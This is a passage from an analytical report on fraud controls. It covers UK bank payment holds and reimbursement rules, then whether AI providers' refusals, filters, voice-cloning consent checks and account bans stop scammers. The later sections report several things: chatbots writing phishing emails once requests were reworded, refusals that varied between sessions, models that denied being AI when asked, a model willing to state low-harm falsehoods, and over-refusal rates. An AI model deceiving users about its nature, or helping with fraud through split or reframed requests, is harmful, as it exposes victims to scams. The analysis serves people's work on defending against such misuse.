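Delaying a payment gives the customer time to escape the pressure of a call and the bank time to investigate. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is being scammed, initially for up to 30 days. The restriction can protect a victim who insists on paying despite the bank's warning.

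Delaying a payment does little good if nobody uses the time to intervene, because a man who spends three hours on the phone with a fake police officer may take another call the next morning. UK banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to customers directly to get them to reconsider a payment, which the banks called "breaking the spell". One firm that introduced payment holds along with many other controls reported losses about 50% below its forecast, but the forecast may have been too high, and the firm can't tell how much of the difference came from the holds.

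### The UK reimbursement rule

In Britain, authorised push payment (APP) fraud means a scam that tricks the victim into making a payment. Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 they refunded 68% of these losses, while most other firms refunded 17%.

Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The firm that sent the money and the one that received it each bear half the cost. They can deduct up to £100 from a refund or refuse to refund a customer who didn't take enough care, but they can do neither if a vulnerability made it harder for that customer to protect themselves. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and transfers between a customer's own accounts unless a fraudster controlled the receiving one.

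Receiving firms had generally paid nothing before, so the rule gave them a new reason to look for mule accounts. Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses over Faster Payments, the main UK system for instant transfers, were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent by Faster Payments | £181 | £116 |
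| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on international payments | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million (2023) | £153 million (2025) |

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Losses were also falling before it took effect. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) reports losses of £145 million in the first half of 2024, down 18%. Banks had known the final rules since December 2023 and may have reduced losses by preparing early, but something else could have caused part of the fall.

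Frontier Economics cites differences between firms as evidence that the rule had an effect. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52–94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. We would expect this pattern if the prospect of paying refunds made firms act, but firms with unusually high rates in one year tend to improve the next year anyway, and a fast-growing firm's rate will fall if its scam losses stay the same. The interviews are better evidence that incentives mattered. One firm that hadn't signed the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

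UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims are slow to report. It says victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only losses reported within six months, which made up about 80% of the value reported for 2023. Frontier Economics accepts that it can't yet measure the effect on longer scams. The evidence that the rule works is therefore stronger for a quick call from a fake bank employee than for romance-baiting.

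The data also don't separate out scams that used AI, so they don't show how well payment rules work against cloned voices or automated conversations. They do suggest that the rules can reduce losses even while AI tools are spreading. Frontier Economics thinks its estimate of the benefits is conservative, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, but it couldn't measure that growth.

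The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the reimbursement rule, whereas Frontier Economics says the rule was "at least partially" responsible.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms reimbursed 88% of the money lost in the first 18 months, or £316 million, and compares this with 61% in 2024. But Frontier Economics explains that the regulator's measure leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. Only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were in scope. The increase from 54% to 65% is a fairer comparison because it includes all confirmed scam losses in both periods.

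Other governments have divided responsibility differently. Singapore's framework of December 2024 makes banks and phone companies pay for some phishing losses if they neglected specified duties, but it doesn't cover payments that victims authorised. An Australian law passed in February 2025 requires banks, phone companies and online platforms to act against scams, and ties compensation to breaches of those duties. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that banks should refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. These rules cover different frauds, so comparing national loss totals wouldn't show which works best.

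### The Fideuram transfers

The Fideuram case is a useful test of these controls because the dates and amounts of the transfers are known. The table gives the likely effect of each control on the eleven payments.

| Control | Likely effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the chief executive's usual number | Stops every payment | Minutes |
| Second approver who trusts the chairman | None | A little staff time |
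| Second approver who contacts Intesa independently | Stops every payment | Minutes or hours |
| Requirement for a verified digital signature on the power of attorney | Exposes the forgery | Set-up, then seconds per document |
| Caller-ID authentication or passkeys | None | Little |
| Payee name check | Probably none | Seconds |
| 24-hour hold at Fideuram without further enquiries | Moves every payment back a day | One day |
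| 72-hour hold on money leaving the Portuguese accounts | Keeps up to €52.6 million within reach | Up to three days |
| Reimbursement under the UK rule | None | None |

Fideuram's head of finance was already something like a second approver, but the fraudsters had messaged him too. He needed to confirm the request through a source that didn't depend on the chairman or the WhatsApp message.

The payments would probably have passed a name check, because the fraudsters supplied the payment details and had no need to give false names for the receiving companies. A limit based only on payment size might not have helped much either. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) reports that a request for nearly €100 million was normal for this kind of deal and well within Fideuram's means. The fake chief executive also hinted at technical problems to explain why Intesa couldn't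 make the payments itself.

The 24-hour hold would have helped only if somebody at Fideuram had used the day to call Intesa. Banco BPI warned Fideuram two days after the first transfer. Holding every payment for a day would have delayed the money's arrival at Banco BPI by a day, and might have delayed the warning by a day too. Reuters' sources say Fideuram itself spotted the irregularities. If they are right, running the same checks before releasing the money might have prevented the loss.

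A 72-hour hold on each payment in Portugal would have kept all €52.6 million in the accounts, instead of €13.1 million, because the warning came before even the first hold would have ended. But banks would also have to hold payments to many honest companies, some of which need to pay staff or suppliers on the day money arrives. Banks could limit the harm by holding only unusually large sums sent to new accounts.

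If the acquisition had been real, holding the full €95 million for a day would have cost about €5,200 in interest at 2% a year. Missing a deadline could cost much more, which is why fraudsters often invent one. Calling the chief executive would have avoided most of this trade-off between the cost of delay and the risk of fraud.

The UK rule wouldn't have refunded Fideuram, because it covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities, and excludes international payments. Refunds also don't recover stolen money. UK firms that sent payments later recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

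### Objections to payment controls

The first drawback of payment controls is that they delay legitimate payments. After the UK rule took effect, £116 of every £1 million sent went to scammers. If a bank held 1% of payments by value, it would hold £10,000 of that million, and even if this included the whole £116, about 99% of the held money would be legitimate. Frontier Economics found that extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those going abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that use of Faster Payments kept growing. But total use is a poor measure of how much trouble a delay causes someone who urgently needs to pay a deposit.

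Banks might also avoid refunds by refusing customers who seem risky. A recent immigrant with no local credit history could find it harder to open an account. Payment firms and others raised this concern with Frontier Economics, which found no clear evidence of serious harm in the first year. But firms apply the special protections for vulnerable customers unevenly. They identified vulnerability in 2% to 38% of claims, probably because their methods differ as well as their customers.

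Another objection is that guaranteed refunds make people careless. In January 2025 only 24% of UK consumers knew about the rule, so it couldn't have changed most people's behaviour by then. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports a survey for the regulator in which reimbursed victims felt more vigilant. That is weak evidence, because people who feel vigilant may not act carefully, and the result covers only people who had already been scammed. Carelessness could still increase as more people learn about refunds.

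Banks also complain that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. In the UK, 69% of cases and 30% of losses start on online platforms, while 12% of cases and 31% of losses start with calls and texts. The banks have a point, since a platform can remove a fake profile before the victim contacts a bank, but the bank is often the last firm that can stop the money. Making platforms and phone companies pay a share of the cost would give them a reason to act without removing the banks' incentive. The burden on banks has also been uneven. Total refunds barely changed because losses fell, but one firm's refund costs rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue.

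The most serious objection is that criminals will switch to payments the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that the £73 million fall in losses exceeded firms' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. If an assumed £18 million fall in scams not yet reported is added, and the whole £39 million rise in international losses is attributed to the rule, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

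The rise in losses through cryptocurrency exchanges shouldn't simply be subtracted as well, because most firms had already included those payments in the data behind the £73 million. The rise also began in 2023, before the rule. But it shows where protection is weakest, because a victim who sends money to her own account at an exchange and then passes it to a fraudster usually has no right to a refund under the rule. Her bank could have questioned or delayed the first payment, though.

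## Whether model refusals and provider controls prevent misuse

A bank acts near the end of a fraud, when the victim is about to pay. AI providers could act much earlier, by refusing to write the messages or clone the voices. If their controls worked, fraudsters would lose access to cheap AI tailoring, translation and voice cloning, though they could return to their earlier methods.

### The layers a provider controls

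Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters (2025) that a request to a chatbot usually goes through three stages. Filters check the request before it reaches the language model. The model, trained to be helpful but to decline harmful requests, then writes an answer or a refusal. More filters check the response before the user sees it.

Providers also have controls outside the conversation. Besides refusals and filters, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists "offline detection and threat disruption", which means looking for misuse in past activity and cutting off the people responsible. Voice-cloning firms can demand proof that the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned, and any provider can check who its customers are.

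| Control | When it acts | What the provider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Before the model answers | The request |
| Refusal | When the model answers | The conversation so far |
| Output filter | Before the user sees the answer | The answer |
| Consent check | Before cloning a voice | The recording and the speaker's permission |
| Identity check | When the customer signs up | Name, email address, payment card |
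| Account monitoring | Hours or weeks later | Everything the account has done |

The provider doesn't see what happens on WhatsApp or at the victim's bank unless the fraudster pastes it into the chat.

### Harmless parts of a harmful plan

A gang trying to steal professors' passwords might ask a model to summarise a professor's public work, write her a seminar invitation, and translate a friendly reply into German. Conference organisers routinely make the same requests. The fraud depends on a fake login page and the gang's intentions, neither of which appears in the text. A provider might notice only by connecting the requests, for example if one account profiled 4,000 people and invited them all to events in the names of 12 different organisations.

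Romance-baiting is harder still to recognise, because most of its messages are kind. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to software developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each lasting seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day and ending before anyone asked for money. Three experts checked a random 40% of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote tax scams, fake-overpayment scams and ordinary chats. The table shows the share of dialogues in which a filter flagged at least one message.

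| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues put the filters' success rate on romance-baiting at zero because every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for example, classified "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. It flagged 18.8% of dialogues but only about one in 1,300 messages, since each dialogue contained hundreds of messages.

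The filters missed romance-baiting for different reasons. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly check for abusive language, so they also missed every tax scam. Llama Guard 3 covers crimes such as fraud and caught nearly all the tax scams, which used urgent threats. Its failure on romance-baiting is therefore better evidence than the other filters' failures that friendly messages contain nothing for a filter to detect.

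The test was nearly impossible for the filters to pass, because they judged one message at a time and the dialogues left out the request for money. It also didn't cover providers' monitoring of whole accounts, and Llama Guard 3, one of the filters tested, dates from 2024.

Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows a conversation over time and looks for patterns such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money. That should work better, but scam compounds hand victims to senior staff before the serious requests begin. If those staff write their own messages, the provider receives the friendly messages but not the talk of money.

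### Whether a model admits to being AI

A provider could at least require its models to admit that they are software. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the instructions they had used for their texting agent, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the models admitted to being software in any of the 300 attempts.

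All three models are now outdated, but a more recent result gives some reason to doubt that newer models would do much better. In safety tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model underlying both Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to state something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. However, denying being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know might not count as low harm.

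Developers have reasons to let models stay in character, since a game or a language-learning app may depend on it. A model's admission that it is an AI would also protect victims only when software sends the messages directly. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers pasted the model's suggestions into the chat, so they could leave out any sentence that revealed the text's source.

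### Chatbots asked for scam emails

Researchers had already found that refusals were easy to avoid when Reuters tested in 2025 whether six popular chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people. When a request made the fraud obvious, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek mostly refused, but Grok wrote the email, with a warning not to use it in real life. The reporters still got deceptive emails from all six with little effort. Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and DeepSeek also gave detailed advice on running a fraud from start to finish.

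Some chatbots answered the same request differently at different times. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new session. ChatGPT and Meta AI were just as inconsistent on a similar request, which Claude and Gemini refused every time.

This inconsistency helps a fraudster less the more often he needs the model. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each answer is independent. A fraudster who wants one template to send to 100,000 people needs about 20 tries. If he wants 1,000 individually tailored emails, he needs about 20,000 tries, which gives the provider far more chances to notice him. Unreliable refusals are therefore a better defence against tailored fraud than against mass phishing, provided the tailored requests look harmful.

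The reporters asked for templates, which fraudsters could already copy for free from old phishing emails. They chose the nine most promising of several dozen emails for Heiding and Lermen's trial with older volunteers. The test is good evidence that refusals were unreliable in 2025, but it is not good evidence that the failures gave criminals much they didn't already have.

Google said it had retrained Gemini after Reuters reported the results. A company can fix the failures it learns about, but fraudsters have no reason to report the ones they find.

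### What the tests of 2026 show

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. In the company's chat app, which gives the model safety instructions, 99.5% of responses didn't help with the harm. On the interface developers use to build their own products, tested without those instructions, the figure was 94.7%, making the failure rate about 11 times as high. The tests left out the extra filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to real customers, so they don't show how often a criminal would succeed. Anthropic also gives no separate figure for fraud.

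Another Anthropic test more closely addresses misuse that is split into harmless-looking tasks. In 160 conversations about political influence campaigns, a simulated user gave the model ordinary tasks, such as editing text or sorting data, and only gradually revealed an intention to deceive. According to Anthropic's reviewers, the model helped with legitimate campaign messages but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made fake accounts look independent. This is encouraging because scammers need similar material for fake profiles.

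But the reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This is a serious weakness in preventing fraud, because a security trainer and a criminal may ask for the same email.

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the safeguards blocked requests that stated the attacker's objective. But in four sessions, outside testers still obtained a working attack by combining individually permissible answers with help from a weaker model. This took a lot of manual work, but assembling a phishing campaign would take much less skill.

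OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. It also does better when the harm is apparent only from the wider context. OpenAI gives no figures for either improvement, but it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. That improvement may not carry over to fraud, because a request for working attack code is much easier to recognise than a request for a friendly text.

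Squire's furniture-scam experiment is a more direct test of current models, and its results are worse. The simulated buyers paid in 61% of the conversations, so the models playing the seller must have complied at least that often. The models that Mai and colleagues questioned about fraud mostly refused or gave generic material. The two studies differed in many ways, but one possible explanation is that models detect fraud more easily when they are asked about it than when they are asked to play a role in it.

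### Consent checks at voice-cloning firms

Voice-cloning firms can screen for misuse more simply than chatbot companies can, because they can check whether the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. For example, a firm can require the speaker to read aloud a sentence it has chosen. A fraudster who wants to impersonate someone's daughter and has only her social-media videos is unlikely to have a recording of her reading that sentence.

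In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six firms didn't take basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. According to Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from public recordings. They succeeded easily at ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to copy the voice.

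The other two firms, Resemble AI and Descript, required more from users. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the researchers easily got past that check too, according to NBC Miami. Descript asked for a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami calls "somewhat effective". The benefit to the public is limited, though, because a fraudster whom Descript turns away can go to a competitor that asks for less.

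Identity checks were also weak. Brookman reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and even Descript asked only for a name, an email address or both. Consumer Reports wants firms to collect payment-card details so investigators can trace a fraudulent clone to a customer. ElevenLabs charged $5, which Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* describes as too little to deter anyone. Investigators could still trace a card payment, though a fraudster may pay with someone else's card.

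ElevenLabs also told Biometric Update that it screens customers and blocks clones of hundreds of public figures. Blocking well-known voices could prevent another fake Biden call, but it wouldn't have protected the mother in Martinez, because her daughter isn't a public figure.

These firms may have improved since Consumer Reports tested them. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan requested figures that would show whether they had, in letters published on the Joint Economic Committee's website (2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how it kept them from returning, how many unauthorised clones it had detected before and after the software produced them, and how often its block on public figures worked. In the reply quoted in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), ElevenLabs describes its safeguards as "comprehensive" but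 gives no success rate. Lovo, Speechify and VEED didn't immediately respond to Axios.

### What banned accounts show

A fraudster who gets past a refusal can still lose his account. Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught scammers using Claude for phishing and banned them, and OpenAI has published several reports on scam networks that used ChatGPT. Some requests from the network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026, such as those for job adverts, might look innocent on their own, but together with the network's fake passports and trading screens they point to a scam company. These reports are good evidence that monitoring can reveal intent that no single message shows.

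Counts of banned accounts don't measure what share of scammers a provider catches. If a company bans 1,000 scam accounts in a year, those may be most of the scam accounts on its service or one in a hundred. A rise in bans could mean better detection or more crime. The company also seldom knows whether a banned user opened a new account, switched to another model or went back to written scripts.

Accounts from inside scam compounds suggest that bans had done little to prevent misuse by 2025. Three former forced labourers told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who got out of a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border in April 2025, called it "the most-used AI tool" for scammers. That matches what insiders told Gressel and colleagues.

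How quickly a provider finds abusive accounts matters more than how many it bans. Suppose a division has 300 workers with one account each, and replacing a banned account costs $20 in fees and lost time. If accounts last a month, bans cost the division about $200 a day. If they last one day, bans cost $6,000 a day, and the workers lose their saved chats every day.

Monitoring can also make refusals more precise. OpenAI says it has trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Suppose scammers send 100 of every million requests, and a strict setting wrongly refuses 2% of honest ones. If the setting applied to everyone, it would wrongly refuse about 20,000 requests. If it applied only to flagged accounts, and those accounts sent 1,000 of the million requests, 80 of them from scammers, it would wrongly refuse about 18 and still cover most of the scam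 requests.

Fear of exposure may also deter gangs, as it did when compound bosses banned Chinese models. Gangs might avoid American models too if they expected the companies to pass evidence to the police.

### The open-weight objection

The most common objection to these controls is that a fraudster can avoid them by running an open-weight model on his own computer. Czybik and colleagues designed their experiment around such an attacker, who avoids services such as ChatGPT to keep the operation secret. Local models did all the profiling and wrote all the tailored emails, so no AI company could refuse a request or ban an account. The emails cost about three cents each and got clearly more clicks than generic ones.

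The usual reply is that refusals still keep fraudsters from using the best models. The Braunschweig results give a rough idea of what that could be worth. Suppose the best commercial models now write as well as the human expert, whose emails got more than twice as many clicks as the local models' emails. With the costs and conversion rate assumed earlier, a fraudster using the commercial models would make a profit of about $461 per 1,000 emails, compared with $175 using the local models. Refusals would cut his profit by more than half, but he would still have good reason to continue.

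That advantage also shrinks as open-weight models improve. Czybik and colleagues used small models and did not try to get the best possible results from them, so a fraudster with a newer model could probably do better without any provider's help. Refusals by commercial providers would then mainly delay criminals' access to a given level of quality.

Gressel and colleagues concentrated on commercial models because those were the most powerful and syndicates were already using them. The syndicates chose ChatGPT even though they had free alternatives, so it must have offered some advantage, if only convenience. Having to install and maintain a model might deter a lone beginner, but it probably wouldn't deter a syndicate, since some already employ AI specialists.

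The objection is at least as strong for cloned voices. The Joint Economic Committee letters cite researchers at the security firm NCC Group, who found that people with limited skills and money can get the tools to clone a voice in real time.

Pushing criminals towards local models also makes their use of AI harder to observe. Much of what the public knows about AI in scam compounds comes from accounts that OpenAI could examine, but nobody monitors a model running on a gang's own computer.

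The objection shows that refusals cannot prevent AI-enabled fraud, but they may still reduce it. Refusals probably matter least for translation and templates, which weak models handle well, and most for tasks where a better model earns the fraudster much more, such as persuading a doubtful victim to pay.

### What strict refusals cost honest users

A provider that refuses anything resembling fraud would fail people with legitimate requests, such as a university writing fake phishing emails to test its staff, a novelist writing about a swindler, or someone asking whether to trust a suspicious message. Developers call this over-refusal and measure it with requests that touch on sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer.

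Anthropic found that in its chat app, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests and Sonnet 5, another of its 2026 models, refused 1.54%. Fable 5.1 also handled harmful requests in the app slightly better, so a model can improve on both measures at once. In Anthropic's test of cybersecurity tasks, however, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

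Filters for more dangerous subjects can severely limit legitimate use. Claude Fable 5, released earlier in 2026, passed some requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, one testing company found that this happened on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions. Most users therefore never noticed the filters, but specialists in those fields could hardly use the model.

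A company might accept that drawback to prevent a biological attack, but it is much harder to justify for fraud, because the suspicious material would include requests for translations, invitations and affectionate messages, which are among the most ordinary uses of a chatbot. Competition also discourages strict policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

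### Legal duties

American law gives providers little reason to resist that pressure. Reuters found that state and federal measures against AI-enabled fraud generally target the fraudster. Texas, for example, has made it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages, but the law doesn't make AI companies liable when criminals use their services.

Consumer Reports argues that voice-cloning products with minimal safeguards could already violate general consumer-protection law, though a regulator would have to establish that case by case. Anthropic's system card describes a framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, but that framework deals with systemic risks rather than ordinary scams. An American AI company whose product helped write scam messages usually owes the victim nothing, unlike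 a British bank, which may have to refund a customer if it lets a scam payment through.
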